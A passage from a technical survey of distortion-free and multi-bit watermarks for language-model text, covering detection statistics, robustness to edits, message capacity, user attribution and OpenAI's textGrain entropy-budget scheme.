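In this construction, the key is a set of parity checks. Each check covers a few positions in the codeword whose bits should add up to an even number. The encoder adds some random errors, because otherwise anyone who collected enough codewords could recover the checks with linear algebra. The detector treats the text itself as a damaged codeword and counts how many checks hold. In unrelated text, half of them do. If each bit disagrees with the codeword independently with probability e, a check on t positions holds with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2e)ᵗ. For e = 0.2 and t = 3 this is 0.61, so the detector can still find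 the watermark in a long text. More positions per check would hide the code better but make the signal more fragile.

This guarantee, called undetectability, holds however many responses an outsider collects. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2025) gives an example of how much weaker distortion-freeness can be. Suppose a model outputs n fair random bits, and the watermarked version picks one random n-bit string as its key and returns it every time. Any single response has the same distribution as the unwatermarked model's output, but all the responses are identical.

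Undetectability also means that the watermark can't noticeably lower any measure of quality that a computer can evaluate efficiently, since such a drop would distinguish the watermarked model from the original. The guarantee depends on unproved assumptions that certain problems are hard. The main one is that no fast algorithm can solve learning parity with noise, the problem of recovering a secret string from parity equations when some of the answers are wrong.

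Christ and Gunn prove that, in a long enough text, their watermark survives random substitutions at any constant rate below one half and random deletions at any constant rate below one. Golowich and Moitra point out that the result for deletions needs strong assumptions. The edits must affect each position independently, and the language model must behave as if it flipped each bit of the codeword independently with the same probability. Real text violates the second assumption, because earlier words strongly influence later ones.

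Golowich and Moitra's watermark tolerates a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even if an adversary chooses where to make them. Each symbol in its large alphabet identifies a position in a binary codeword, so the detector can tell which position a symbol refers to no matter how far edits have moved it. The proof requires an alphabet that grows with the desired level of security, and text whose average entropy per token is at least a constant fraction of the maximum. Golowich and Moitra suggest grouping consecutive tokens into larger symbols to get a large enough alphabet. Their paper reports no experiments.

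### Sharing more than one bit

Xie and colleagues make each match more informative by sharing a secret number ζ with the detector. Their sampler is a maximal coupling of Q with the hard red-green watermark. If g is the green list's total probability under Q, the sampler picks a green token when ζ is at most g and a red token otherwise.

If the detector kept only whether ζ is below ½, this would be the correlated channel with two groups. Keeping the full value of ζ gives more detail. In watermarked text, ζ is uniform between 0 and g at a green token, and 1 − ζ is uniform between 0 and 1 − g at a red token. The detector adds up ζ for green tokens and 1 − ζ for red ones. The average per token is ½ in ordinary text and ½ − g(1 − g) in watermarked text.

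When the lists are equally likely, the gap is 0.87 standard deviations per token, slightly less than the 1.00 of a match count. At g = 0.9 the gap is 0.31, compared with 0.20 for the match count. The sum of secret numbers does better than the match count whenever the less likely list has probability below about 0.42. For the two-token worst case with λ = 0.9, it reduces the text needed for an expected z of 3.09 from 955 tokens to about 393. It also causes more repetition, because the sampler always picks from the same list when a context recurs with the same labels and ζ, whereas the correlated channel sometimes uses ordinary randomness to choose the list.

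### A model of diluted signals

Xie and colleagues study how many edits a watermark can survive if the detector uses the best possible test. They consider the n green tokens of an edited text. A fraction n^(−p) of these tokens still carries the signal, and at the others ζ is a uniform random number. The red list's total probability, which measures how much choice the language model had, is n^(−q). Both quantities shrink as texts get longer, and larger exponents mean a fainter watermark. Forced tokens count as edited in this analysis because they carry no signal either.

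Xie and colleagues prove that reliable detection is possible in the long run if 2p + q < 1 and impossible if 2p + q > 1. (The informal theorem in their introduction swaps the exponents.) The boundary follows from counting the values of ζ above 1 − n^(−q), a range that intact green tokens never reach. Ordinary text has about n^(1−q) such values, with random variation of about n^((1−q)/2). Watermarked text is missing a fraction n^(−p) of them, or about n^(1−q−p) values. This shortfall is detectable if it is larger than the random variation, which means 2p + q < 1.

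The exponent p counts double because losing intact positions weakens only the signal, while losing uncertainty narrows the slice, reducing both the signal and the noise. If the model always has plenty of choice (q = 0), the limit is p = ½, so roughly √n intact positions are enough, or on the order of 100 among 10,000.

The sum of secret numbers is a cruder test. The watermark shifts it by about n^(1−p−q)/2, but all n tokens contribute noise of order √n, most of it unrelated to the top slice. The test therefore works only if p + q < ½. With 10,000 green tokens, p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, about 16% of the tokens are intact and the red list has probability 0.025. Ordinary text would have about 251 values of ζ in the top slice, and the edited watermarked text would have about 40 fewer, a gap of 2.5 standard deviations. The sum shifts by only 0.7 standard deviations. With 100,000 tokens and the same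 exponents, the gap in the top slice rises to 3.2 standard deviations, while the shift in the sum falls to 0.5.

A real detector doesn't know how wide the slice is. Higher criticism, a test that David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed for finding a few weak effects among many measurements, tries every possible cutoff. It sorts the secret numbers from smallest to largest and computes

$$\max_t\ \sqrt n\,\frac{t/n-\zeta_{(t)}}{\sqrt{\zeta_{(t)}\,(1-\zeta_{(t)})}},$$

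where ζ₍ₜ₎ is the t-th smallest. (Xie and colleagues omit the square root in the denominator, but their analysis needs it.) This test reaches the boundary 2p + q = 1 without knowing Q or the share of edited tokens.

In texts of ordinary length, however, the plain sum works better than higher criticism. Higher criticism searches over all cutoffs, which occasionally gives unwatermarked text a very high score, so its detection threshold has to be high. In simulations, the sum tended to do better up to about 1,000 green tokens. On answers to finance questions with about 370 scored tokens, the sum detected 95% of unedited texts and 83% after a tenth of the tokens were replaced at random, compared with 91% and 62.5% for higher criticism.

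Xie and colleagues also compared watermarks on those finance questions, using the instruction-tuned model Phi-3-mini, a four-token window and a 1% false-positive rate. The last column refers to substitutions that another language model chose to fit the context.

| Watermark | Unedited | 10% of tokens replaced at random | Words substituted in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 95.5 | 95.5 | 92.5 |
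| Maximal coupling | 95.0 | 83.0 | 67.5 |
| Red-green, δ = 1 | 77.5 | 51.5 | 26.0 |

Gumbel-max was clearly the most robust, but its advantage disappeared in a test that imitates an editor improving the text. Phi-3-mini wrote watermarked answers to long-form questions, and a larger Phi-3 model accepted or replaced each token. The larger model replaced 16.5% of the tokens under maximal coupling and 29.8% under Gumbel-max. Detection rates were 48.0% for maximal coupling and 44.5% for Gumbel-max, compared with 95.5% and 100% when 10% of tokens were replaced at random. The higher replacement rate explains part of the drop. The larger model probably also made many of its changes where the smaller one had several plausible tokens to choose from, and those positions provide most of the evidence of a watermark.

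### Misspellings and the choice of hash

*HeavyWater and SimplexWater* includes a smaller test with lowercase text, misspellings in 10% of words, and typing errors in 5% of characters. Compared with Gumbel-max and red-green at δ = 1, the new watermarks had the strongest detection in three of four cases and were competitive in the fourth. Their score tables are not designed to withstand edits, and the paper notes that robustness depends largely on how the detector regenerates the secret. Whatever score the watermark uses, a misspelling can split one token into several, which changes the windows that follow.

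Hashing only the smallest token number in a long window can make the window less fragile. If the numbers are in random order, replacing one token in a window of four changes the smallest number with probability 2/5, whereas it would always change a hash of the whole window. But different windows often share the same smallest number, so secrets repeat more often. In the group's tests on unedited text, window size had a negligible effect on SimplexWater's detection strength.

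### Grouping tokens by meaning

All of these methods treat a synonym as a completely new token. A watermark could instead give words with similar meanings the same label, so that replacing one with another doesn't change the label. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) describes two earlier schemes of this kind. SIR derives its favoured tokens from the meaning of the preceding text, and X-SIR also gives groups of similar tokens the same bonus. Both change the logits. *PMark* (Huo et al.) presents a distortion-free alternative that works with whole sentences instead of tokens.

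*PASA* (Ai and He, 2026) builds a distortion-free version for tokens. It represents each token as a vector that reflects its meaning and sorts the vocabulary into four clusters of similar vectors. The secret is designed as in He and colleagues, but with clusters in place of texts. Suppose "tea" and "coffee" form one cluster with probability 0.8, "water" and "milk" form another with probability 0.2, and no secret value may have probability above 0.25. The secret equals the first cluster with probability 0.25 and the second with probability 0.2, and is otherwise blank. The sampler picks a token from the cluster given by the secret, in proportion to Q. When the secret is blank, the sampler picks from the first cluster, which restores the original probabilities. The detector counts the tokens whose cluster equals the secret.

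The hash also uses only the clusters of the preceding tokens. If an editor changes "coffee" to "tea" and both are in the same cluster, the match and the secrets of the following tokens stay the same. But the choice between "coffee" and "tea" no longer provides any evidence. Every fixed partition has this weakness, because it becomes robust to a substitution by giving up the signal in the choice between the two words.

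Ai and He prove a version of the lower bound on missed detections for edited text. They divide all possible texts into K classes of equivalent meaning and let an editor replace a text with any other in its class. The detector must treat all texts in a class alike, so it can flag each class for at most a fraction α of secrets and catch at most a fraction Kα of watermarked texts. With four classes and α = 0.01, it would catch at most 4%. The method's four clusters group tokens rather than whole texts, and 100 tokens allow 4¹⁰⁰ cluster sequences. The theorem therefore covers edits that keep every token in its cluster, but not paraphrases that reorder the sentence, for which the evidence is experimental.

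The following table shows the percentage of watermarked news texts that each method detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Watermark | Unedited | Tokens replaced by a language model | Paraphrased | Paraphrased with strong reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASA | 100 | 80.4 | 59.0 | 53.8 |
| He and colleagues, without clusters | 99.5 | 14.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | 100 | 87.0 | 40.5 | 11.5 |
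| Red-green | 99.5 | 68.0 | 47.5 | 31.0 |

The method in the second row uses nearly the same secret but no clusters, so grouping by meaning probably accounts for most of the difference between the first two rows. Kuditipudi and colleagues' alignment search still did better than PASA against simple replacements.

Robustness varied little between 3 and 100 clusters but fell quickly above 500, because synonyms then often landed in different clusters. Window length mattered more. With half the tokens replaced, detection fell from 72% to 15% when the window grew from three tokens to eight. However, four clusters and a three-token window allow at most 64 different hash inputs, so the same random numbers recur constantly. Ai and He acknowledge that a very short window may make the text less coherent.

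The detector also has to run a language model to reconstruct the secret's distribution, although a small one can be enough. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model that had a compatible tokenizer, detection was perfect on unedited text from the base version of Llama-2-13B. For the chat version, detection was only about 88% on unedited text, even with a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

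## Carrying a message instead of a yes or no

A provider that finds its watermark in a text may also want to know which customer requested the text or which version of the model wrote it. The correlated channel can carry this information as a message. To encode a message bit M, the software steers the token's label towards S + M modulo 2 instead of the secret bit S. This target equals S when M is 0 and the opposite of S when M is 1. Because S is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so is the target for every message, and the next-token distribution still doesn't change on average. The decoder knows S and sees the label, so it counts each match as a vote for 0 and each mismatch as a vote for 1. In the drinks example with s = 0 and a message bit of 1, the target is 1, so the software usually writes "coffee" or "water".

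For a longer message, a hash of the preceding tokens can determine which message bit each token carries. *BiMark* does this, and its decoder pools the votes from all its partitions. Alternatively, every token can depend on the whole message. Fernandez and colleagues treat each possible message as a separate key, test the text with all of them and pick the one that fits best.

A decoder recovers the full message much more often when every token depends on the whole message than when each token carries a single bit. Suppose a 100-token text carries 16 bits, and each label matches its target with probability 0.75. If each bit gets six or seven tokens, majority votes recover all 16 bits in about 20% of texts. If every token depends on the whole message, the message with the most matches is the right one in about 80% of texts. But this takes more computation, because the decoder has to score all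 65,536 possible messages.

### The capacity of a token

The rate of a watermark is the number of message bits divided by the number of tokens. Its capacity is the highest rate at which long enough texts make the probability of decoding the wrong message as small as desired. Gilani, Vithana and colleagues (2026) derive the capacity of distortion-free watermarks in *ArcMark*. Several of them also worked on the correlated channel.

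In their model, the embedder learns each next-token distribution Q only when it is about to write that token. To learn later ones in advance, it would have to run the language model on every possible continuation. The decoder never learns Q. Gilani and colleagues treat each Q as a random draw from a fixed source, independent of the draws at other positions, and prove that the capacity is

$$R_{\text{cap}}=\max_{P_W,\;x(w,q)} I(W;X)\quad\text{with}\quad \Pr(X=x\mid Q=q)=q(x).$$

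W is a random instruction that combines the message with the side information, and the rule x(w, q) turns an instruction w and a next-token distribution q into a token X. As usual, the watermark must be distortion-free, meaning that X follows q when averaged over the instructions. The mutual information I(W; X) = H(X) − H(X|W) is the number of bits by which seeing the token reduces uncertainty about the instruction.

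The proof that this rate is achievable adds a shared random number to the message's code symbol, so that the instruction has the same distribution for every message. The proof that no watermark can do better uses Fano's inequality. If a decoder recovers k bits reliably, the tokens must carry almost k bits of information about the message, and n tokens can carry at most n times the maximum of I(W; X).

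### Two equally likely tokens

Gilani and colleagues solve the maximization for one simple source. At each position the model chooses between two tokens with probability ½ each, and every pair from a vocabulary of N tokens is equally likely. Every token then appears equally often, so H(X) is log₂ N under any rule. The choice of rule therefore affects only H(X|W), which is lowest when each instruction favours as few tokens as possible.

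The best rule ranks all the tokens. One instruction always writes the higher-ranked token of the pair, and the other always writes the lower-ranked one. Under the first instruction, the top token wins all N − 1 pairs that contain it, the second wins N − 2, and so on. No rule can concentrate the wins more. Any t tokens can win at most the pairs that contain one of them, and the top t tokens win all of those. The capacity is therefore

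$$R_{\text{cap}}=\log_2 N+\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\frac{t}{\binom N2}\log_2\frac{t}{\binom N2}.$$

This is 1 bit for two tokens and ⅔ for three. As N grows, it falls towards 1 − 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.279 bits per token.

The model's choice contains a full bit of entropy, but most of it is lost because the decoder doesn't know what the other token was. A token near the top of the ranking would have ranked above almost any alternative, so it strongly suggests the first instruction, while a token in the middle could have been chosen under either.

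A random two-way partition does worse on the same source. Its match rate for two equally likely tokens is ¾ in a large vocabulary, so the decoder receives each bit through a binary symmetric channel that flips it with probability ¼. The capacity of that channel is

$$1-h_2\left(\tfrac14\right)\approx 0.189,$$

where h₂ is the entropy of a biased coin in bits. The labels reveal only which group the token is in, while a ranking also indicates how much to trust each token. Using three groups instead of two would reduce the rate further, to about 0.149.

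On this source, an embedder that knew every Q in advance could send almost the full bit per position, even to a decoder that doesn't know Q. Over n positions, the model has 2ⁿ equally likely texts. If the key assigns a random message to every conceivable text, and there are far fewer than 2ⁿ messages, some of the likely texts will almost certainly carry the intended message, and the embedder can choose among them. *Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) pursues these higher rates with models that don't have to write one token at a time.

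### How ArcMark works

ArcMark arranges the tokens in a circle instead of a ranking. For a message m of k bits, it does the following at each position.

1. The key and the preceding tokens determine a list G of k random numbers between 0 and p − 1, a random shift, and a random order of the vocabulary.
2. The software adds up the numbers in G at the places where m has a 1, and takes the remainder after division by p. With m = 101, G = (3, 6, 7) and p = 8, the sum is 10 and the code symbol is 2.
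3. It converts the symbol to an angle, here 2/8 of a full turn or 90°, and adds the shift. The result is the target. The shift makes every target equally likely, whatever the message is.
4. It places the tokens at equal distances around the circle in the random order.
5. It finds the coupling of tokens and targets that keeps Q intact and has the smallest average angular distance. This is an optimal transport problem, which Sinkhorn's algorithm solves approximately. The software then draws the token from the column for the current target.

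Step 2 uses a random linear code, so every token depends on the whole message. For the four drinks with four possible targets, one optimal coupling gives these sampling probabilities.

| Token and its angle | Target 0° | Target 90° | Target 180° | Target 270° | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea, 0° | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| coffee, 90° | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 |
| water, 180° | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.15 |
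| milk, 270° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The token matches the target 70% of the time, the same rate as a correlated channel that gives each drink its own group. The correlated channel does not specify where the surplus probability goes, and ArcMark assigns it to nearby targets. "Tea" usually replaces "milk", its neighbour on the circle. The average distance from the target is 31.5°, compared with 90° if the target had no influence.

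The decoder needs the key and the text but not the model. It subtracts the shift from each token's angle, compares the result with the code symbol that each possible message would have produced, and adds up the distances over the text. It then picks the message with the smallest total. This requires computing 65,536 totals for a 2-byte message and 4.3 billion for a 4-byte one.

Gilani and colleagues prove that ArcMark reaches capacity on the two-token source. Distance from any target gives a ranking of the tokens, and the sampler writes the nearer of the two, as the optimal rule requires. The proof needs as many symbols and shifts as there are tokens, a slight offset of the targets to prevent ties, and a decoder that adds up a logarithmic function of the distance. In practice, adding up plain distances worked about as well.

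The proof covers only this source, although ArcMark runs with any language model. In real text the options are rarely equally likely, and each Q depends on the words before it. Gilani and colleagues say calculating the capacity for more realistic sources is still a challenge, so nobody knows how close ArcMark comes to capacity on real text.

### Message accuracy

Gilani and colleagues tested payloads of 1 to 4 bytes on Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, prompting them with news-like web text. They counted a message as recovered only if every bit was right. The table shows the percentage of 2-byte messages recovered across 1,000 texts. For the last two rows, an editor translated part of the text into French and back, at attack ratios of 0.1 and 0.3.

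| Text | ArcMark, Llama3-8B | BiMark, Llama3-8B | ArcMark, Qwen3-8B | BiMark, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 59.8 | 15.3 | 46.6 | 9.0 |
| 100 tokens | 90.3 | 53.0 | 80.5 | 39.5 |
| 200 tokens | 97.0 | 85.6 | 91.6 | 73.7 |
| 300 tokens | 97.6 | 94.2 | 93.7 | 83.1 |
| 300 tokens, ratio 0.1 | 95.5 | 85.8 | 88.6 | 72.4 |
| 300 tokens, ratio 0.3 | 90.4 | 77.1 | 83.4 | 61.8 |

ArcMark's lead is large for short or edited texts, but only 3.4 percentage points for unedited 300-token texts from Llama3-8B. The lead also grew with the payload, and the trend was the same for Mistral-7B. Gilani and colleagues describe ArcMark as robust to substitutions, but the only attack in these figures is back-translation, which doesn't show how accuracy falls when an editor replaces individual tokens at random.

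BiMark sometimes does better than ArcMark at the simpler task of detecting the watermark. With a 1-byte message, 50 tokens and a 1% false-positive rate, BiMark detected 84.6% of texts from Mistral-7B and ArcMark detected 75.7%. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 80.6% and 72.8%. With 150 tokens or more, both methods detected at least 95% of texts on every model.

With 2-byte messages, perplexity at 300 tokens on Llama3-8B was 5.16 for ArcMark and 5.77 for BiMark, compared with 5.37 for unwatermarked text. Gilani and colleagues point out that ArcMark is closer to the unwatermarked value. But ArcMark's perplexity is still 0.21 below that value, a gap of about 2.6 standard errors that grew steadily from almost nothing at 50 tokens. Repeated windows could explain the lower perplexity, because repetitive text is more predictable.

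Tests of message accuracy also assume that the text has a watermark. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, object that most texts a decoder receives in practice have none. A decoder that always picks the best-fitting message will return one for any human-written text. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem in their multi-bit theory by including "no message" among the possible answers.

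In a match test, this safeguard increases the number of tokens needed for detection. If a decoder tries 65,536 messages and the overall false-positive rate must stay at 1 in 1,000, each message may cause a false alarm only once in about 65 million texts. The required z-score rises from 3.09 to about 5.54. At a match rate of 0.75, the expected score reaches that threshold after 123 tokens instead of 38. Carrying 16 bits therefore takes 85 extra tokens, which is again 0.19 bits per token.

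Gloaguen and colleagues' own watermark avoids the search over all messages. It gives every token one random label for each message bit and favours tokens whose labels agree with as many bits as possible. For the message 010, a token labelled 011 agrees with two of the three bits. The decoder takes a majority vote for each bit and uses a binomial test to measure how reliable each vote is, so it can report only the reliable bits. During generation, the software also tracks the votes so far and gives priority to the bits that are losing. ArcMark doesn't use this feedback, though Gilani and colleagues expect that it would reduce errors. The main version of Gloaguen and colleagues' watermark distorts Q, but a version based on SynthID-Text does not.

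### A budget for distortion

ArcMark preserves Q only on average over the secret key. In *SIMPLEMARK*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this is not enough, because an actual text comes from one particular key. They instead keep the watermarked distribution within ε of Q for every key and message, measured by either total variation or KL divergence.

With ε = 0, this definition rules out every watermark, because each token has distribution Q whatever the key and the message are, so it carries no information about the message and the capacity is zero. For two equally likely tokens that the decoder knows, a total variation limit of ε allows probabilities of ½ + ε and ½ − ε, so each token carries 1 − h₂(½ + ε) bits, which is 0.029 bits at ε = 0.1 and 0.119 at ε = 0.2. For small ε, halving the limit cuts the rate to about a quarter.

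The SimpleMark watermark keeps the 53 most likely tokens at each step and uses the key to number them at random. An error-correcting code and a secret shift select one number as the target. The software raises that token's probability by ε, up to a maximum of 1, and scales down all the others in proportion. For example, if ε = 0.05 and the target is "milk", its probability rises from 0.05 to 0.10. This adjustment takes only a few operations, whereas ArcMark has to solve a transport problem.

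This rule distorts Q even on average, because unlikely tokens gain more as targets than they lose when another token is the target. If each of the four drinks is equally likely to be the target, "milk" appears 6.0% of the time instead of 5%. To avoid producing absurd tokens, Kim and colleagues cap the increase at a factor such as 1,500. In their reasoning tests, the cap applied at about 91% of tokens. With a total variation budget of 0.05, the target token's original probability in those cases was below 0.003%.

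SimpleMark's decoder reruns the language model on the prompt and text to recover every Q, and picks the message that makes the text most likely. With ε = 0.15, SimpleMark recovered messages from 300-token texts better than ArcMark and BiMark did, and it remained competitive with smaller budgets, but the other two had to decode without the model. SimpleMark's accuracy fell quickly as Kim and colleagues replaced more of the tokens with random words. At ε = 0.05, it caused no clear loss of quality on mathematics, science and programming problems.

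To measure distortion under a fixed key, Kim and colleagues sampled the next token 10,000 times for each of ten prompts, with and without each watermark. The total variation between the watermarked and unwatermarked samples was 0.46–0.57 for ArcMark and 0.51–0.65 for BiMark, while SimpleMark stayed within its budget apart from sampling noise. This is again the problem of repeated contexts, since all 10,000 samples for a prompt share one secret.

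If the secrets are fresh, a single text from ArcMark gives an outsider no evidence of a watermark. SimpleMark's budget ε applies to each token, and over n tokens the guaranteed limit on total variation is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 300 tokens at ε = 0.05, that limit is almost 1, so it guarantees practically nothing about the whole text.

### Naming one user among many

A message that identifies a user can lead to an accusation, so a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, calculate how much text a reliable accusation needs. For distortion-free watermarks with an independent key for each of N users, they prove that the best possible length is about

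$$n\approx\frac{\log N+\log(1/\delta)}{h},$$

where h is the model's entropy per token and δ is the allowed probability of accusing any innocent user at all.

In their construction, a user's key completely determines the text. The decoder names a user only if that user's key reproduces the text x exactly and the text's probability under the model, Q(x), is below δ/N. An innocent user's key reproduces x with probability Q(x), so the chance of wrongly naming any particular innocent user is below δ/N. A typical text meets the probability bound once it contains log(N/δ) bits of entropy. For a million users and δ = 0.001, that is about 30 bits, which takes 30 tokens at one bit per token or 300 tokens at a tenth of a bit per token.

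A decoder that names any user whose key fits, without checking the text's probability, needs enough text that no other key fits by chance. The amount depends on how often two independent texts coincide, and predictable texts coincide especially often. If the model always chooses between tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, then by this analysis the decoder needs 1.64 times as much text. Li and colleagues measured a factor of about 1.6 on GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Qwen2.5. In theory, the factor can be arbitrarily large.

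The formula also applies to any payload of ℓ bits, with N = 2^ℓ. On the source with two equally likely tokens, a 16-bit payload takes about 16 tokens if the decoder has the model, not counting the allowance for false accusations. It takes 57 tokens at ArcMark's capacity and 85 with a random two-way partition.

If the watermark instead limits the KL divergence of each token to Δ, each token can reveal at most Δ about the user. Any rule for naming one of N users then errs with probability at least

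$$1-\frac{n\Delta+\log 2}{\log N}.$$

With 65,536 users, Δ = 0.05 nats and 100 tokens, at least 49% of the answers are wrong. Reliable answers are impossible below about 208 tokens, and this applies to SimpleMark with the same KL budget. A user's identity and any extra payload, such as a timestamp, must share the limited information the text can carry.

If a single test can detect the watermark whichever user's key produced it, detection doesn't get harder as the number of users grows. With enough users, there is then a range of text lengths at which a provider can be sure that its model wrote a text but can't tell for which user. Li and colleagues prove that this range grows in proportion to log N.

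Their decoder for distortion-free watermarks needs the model and the list of all keys, and it fails if a single word is inserted. It is not yet known whether attribution at the same rate can survive edits.

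## Limiting how much of the randomness the key controls

When a user's key completely determines the text, as in the attribution scheme of Li, Gao and colleagues, detection is as strong as it can be. But the model then gives the same answer every time it gets the same prompt. Gumbel-max has this problem, because everyone who sends the same prompt gets the same first token, then the same window for the second, and so on. Repeated-context masking doesn't help if its list of used windows covers only one response.

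### Entropy removed and evidence gained

One measure of the lost variety is the entropy of Q minus the average entropy that remains once the secret is fixed. For the four drinks, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, Q has 1.65 bits of entropy. The correlated channel with "tea" and "milk" in one group and "coffee" and "water" in the other leaves 0.89 bits on average, so it removes 46% of the entropy, while Gumbel-max removes all of it.

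The correlated channel can remove at most log₂ k bits of randomness from any token, but the share it removes varies widely. With k = 2, it can remove all the randomness from a choice between two equally likely tokens, but at most about a tenth from a choice among a thousand equally likely tokens. An entropy budget β caps this share in advance.

The entropy removed also limits detection. A detector that knows Q can measure the evidence in token x and secret s by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, log(Q(x | s)/Q(x)). Because the watermark preserves Q on average, the expected evidence in watermarked text is

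$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{Q(X\mid S)}{Q(X)}\right]=H(Q)-\mathbb{E}_S\big[H(Q(\cdot\mid S))\big],$$

which is exactly the entropy removed. A detector without Q gets less. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, accordingly state that no distortion-free watermark can yield more evidence per token than the entropy it removes.

For a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the evidence has to reach about log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If every token choice had the same entropy as the choice among the drinks, even the best detector would need about 6 tokens under Gumbel-max, 13 if the watermark removed 46% of the entropy, and 30 if it removed 20%.

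A small budget leaves a lot of variety in a long answer. If each of 200 tokens has one bit of entropy, a watermark with β = 0.2 leaves at least 160 bits on average, so two identical answers would be extremely unlikely. The reduced variety is easier to notice at the level of single words.

### How textGrain works

OpenAI's textGrain, announced in October 2026, sets the budget directly. Xiang Li, Garrett Wen and colleagues describe it in a technical report. The procedure for each token is as follows.

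1. The key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into blocks. The software adds up the probabilities in each block.
2. The key and the same tokens fill a table with random scores from a Gumbel distribution. The table has one row per block and k columns.
3. The software finds the coupling of blocks and columns with the highest expected score. The coupling must give each block its probability under Q and each column probability 1/k, and the columns may determine at most a share β of the token's entropy.
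4. The key selects one column at random.
5. The software draws a block from that column of the coupling, and then a token from the block in proportion to Q. Both draws use fresh randomness that isn't part of the key.

If Y is the block, S the column and G(y, s) the score, step 3 solves

$$\max_P \sum_{y,s}P(y,s)\,G(y,s)\quad\text{with}\quad I(Y;S)\le\beta H(Q),$$

where the mutual information I(Y; S) is the entropy that knowing the column removes from the block. It is also the entropy removed from the token, because the choice within a block doesn't depend on the column.

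Suppose there are two blocks, "tea" with "milk" and "coffee" with "water", and two columns. The first block scores 1.5 in column 1 and 0.2 in column 2, and the second block scores −0.4 and 0.9. Pairing the first block with column 1 and the second with column 2 gives high scores. Without a budget, the best coupling is the one the correlated channel uses. With β = 0.2, more of the sampler's choice has to be random.

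| Token | Q | Column 1, no limit | Column 2, no limit | Column 1, β = 0.2 | Column 2, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.50 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.793 | 0.207 |
| coffee | 0.30 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.085 | 0.515 |
| water | 0.15 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.043 | 0.257 |
| milk | 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.009 | 0.079 | 0.021 |

The columns in each pair average to Q. Two people who send the same prompt get the same drink with probability 0.51 at β = 0.2, compared with 0.65 without a limit and 0.37 without a watermark.

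The detector rebuilds the blocks, the table and the column from the key, and looks up the score G of the written token's block in that column. It converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, $U = e^{-e^{-G}}$, and adds up −log(1 − U) over the text, as Aaronson's detector does. If the key selects column 1 and the text has "tea", U is 0.80 and the token adds 1.61, while "coffee" would add 0.25. Across all possible tables, ordinary text averages 1 per token, and the sum follows a Gamma distribution, which gives exact p-values. The detector scores only the first occurrence of each window.

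### What textGrain takes from earlier designs

The blocks correspond to the groups that the partition bits define in the correlated channel, and the column corresponds to the side information S. textGrain replaces the match score with random scores. As with the correlated channel, any one table preserves Q when averaged over the columns, so for a single token only the choice of column has to be secret.

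SimplexWater and HeavyWater, from *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, also couple tokens with the columns of a score table, but their tables have a row for every token. textGrain's solver handles only a few blocks of tokens, but its watermark can't use the choice between two tokens in the same block. All three methods use Sinkhorn's algorithm, which includes an entropy term. SimplexWater and HeavyWater give this term a small weight only to speed up the calculation, while textGrain increases the weight to meet the budget.

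The maximal-coupling watermark of Xie and colleagues also uses fresh randomness to draw the token within a group. Xiang Li and Weijie Su worked on both this watermark and textGrain.

### Why finite columns make detection harder

*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) examines how much editing textGrain can survive, using Xie and colleagues' model of diluted signals. Of n scored positions, a share n^(−p) still carries the watermark, and all tokens except the most likely one have a total probability of about n^(−q). Reliable detection is possible as n grows under the following conditions.

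| Watermark | Detectable if |
|---|---|
| Gumbel-max and maximal coupling | 2p + q < 1 |
| textGrain, fixed number of columns | p + q < ½ |
| textGrain, columns increasing as n^c | 2p + 2q − min(c, q) < 1 |

The first two conditions agree when the model has plenty of choice (q = 0), but differ more as text becomes more predictable. In a text with 10,000 scored tokens and q = 0.4, the most likely token typically has probability 0.975. Ignoring constants, Gumbel-max then needs about 6% of the positions to survive editing, while textGrain needs about 40%.

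In an unedited text of a million tokens, a model that writes an unusual token once in 10,000 positions will write about 100 of them. Gumbel-max chooses an unusual token only when its U is extremely close to 1, so about 63 of the 100 will have U above 0.9999. Ordinary text of the same length has about 100 values above 0.9999, with a standard deviation of 10, and the watermarked text has about 163, so the detector can easily tell them apart.

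With two columns, textGrain places the unusual block using the better of only two random scores. That score is rarely near the top of the range, so the unusual tokens have U spread widely between 0 and 1. They might raise the count of tokens with U above ½ by at most 100, but that count varies by about 500 by chance.

More columns give the sampler more scores to choose from. With k columns, the best score is typically in the top 1/k of the range, which concentrates the signal. Adding columns improves detection until k is about one divided by the unusual token's probability, or 10,000 in this example. The solver's work per token grows at least in proportion to the number of columns.

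The entropy budget deliberately weakens the watermark, but it does not cause the loss. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show this with a toy watermark that follows the Gumbel-max choice of block with some probability and otherwise draws the block from Q with fresh randomness. They set this probability so that the toy removes exactly as much entropy as textGrain's budget allows. In long unedited texts like the million-token example, the toy remains detectable, while textGrain with two columns does not.

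With too few columns, raising the budget β stops helping beyond a certain point. For example, if the unusual token has probability 0.01 and there are two columns, the key can determine at most about 12% of the token's entropy, so raising β beyond 0.12 would change nothing. Detection becomes harder if the budget shrinks as the text gets longer. If β falls as n^(−r) and the number of columns is fixed, the condition becomes 2p + 2q + r < 1.

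### When adding up the scores is enough

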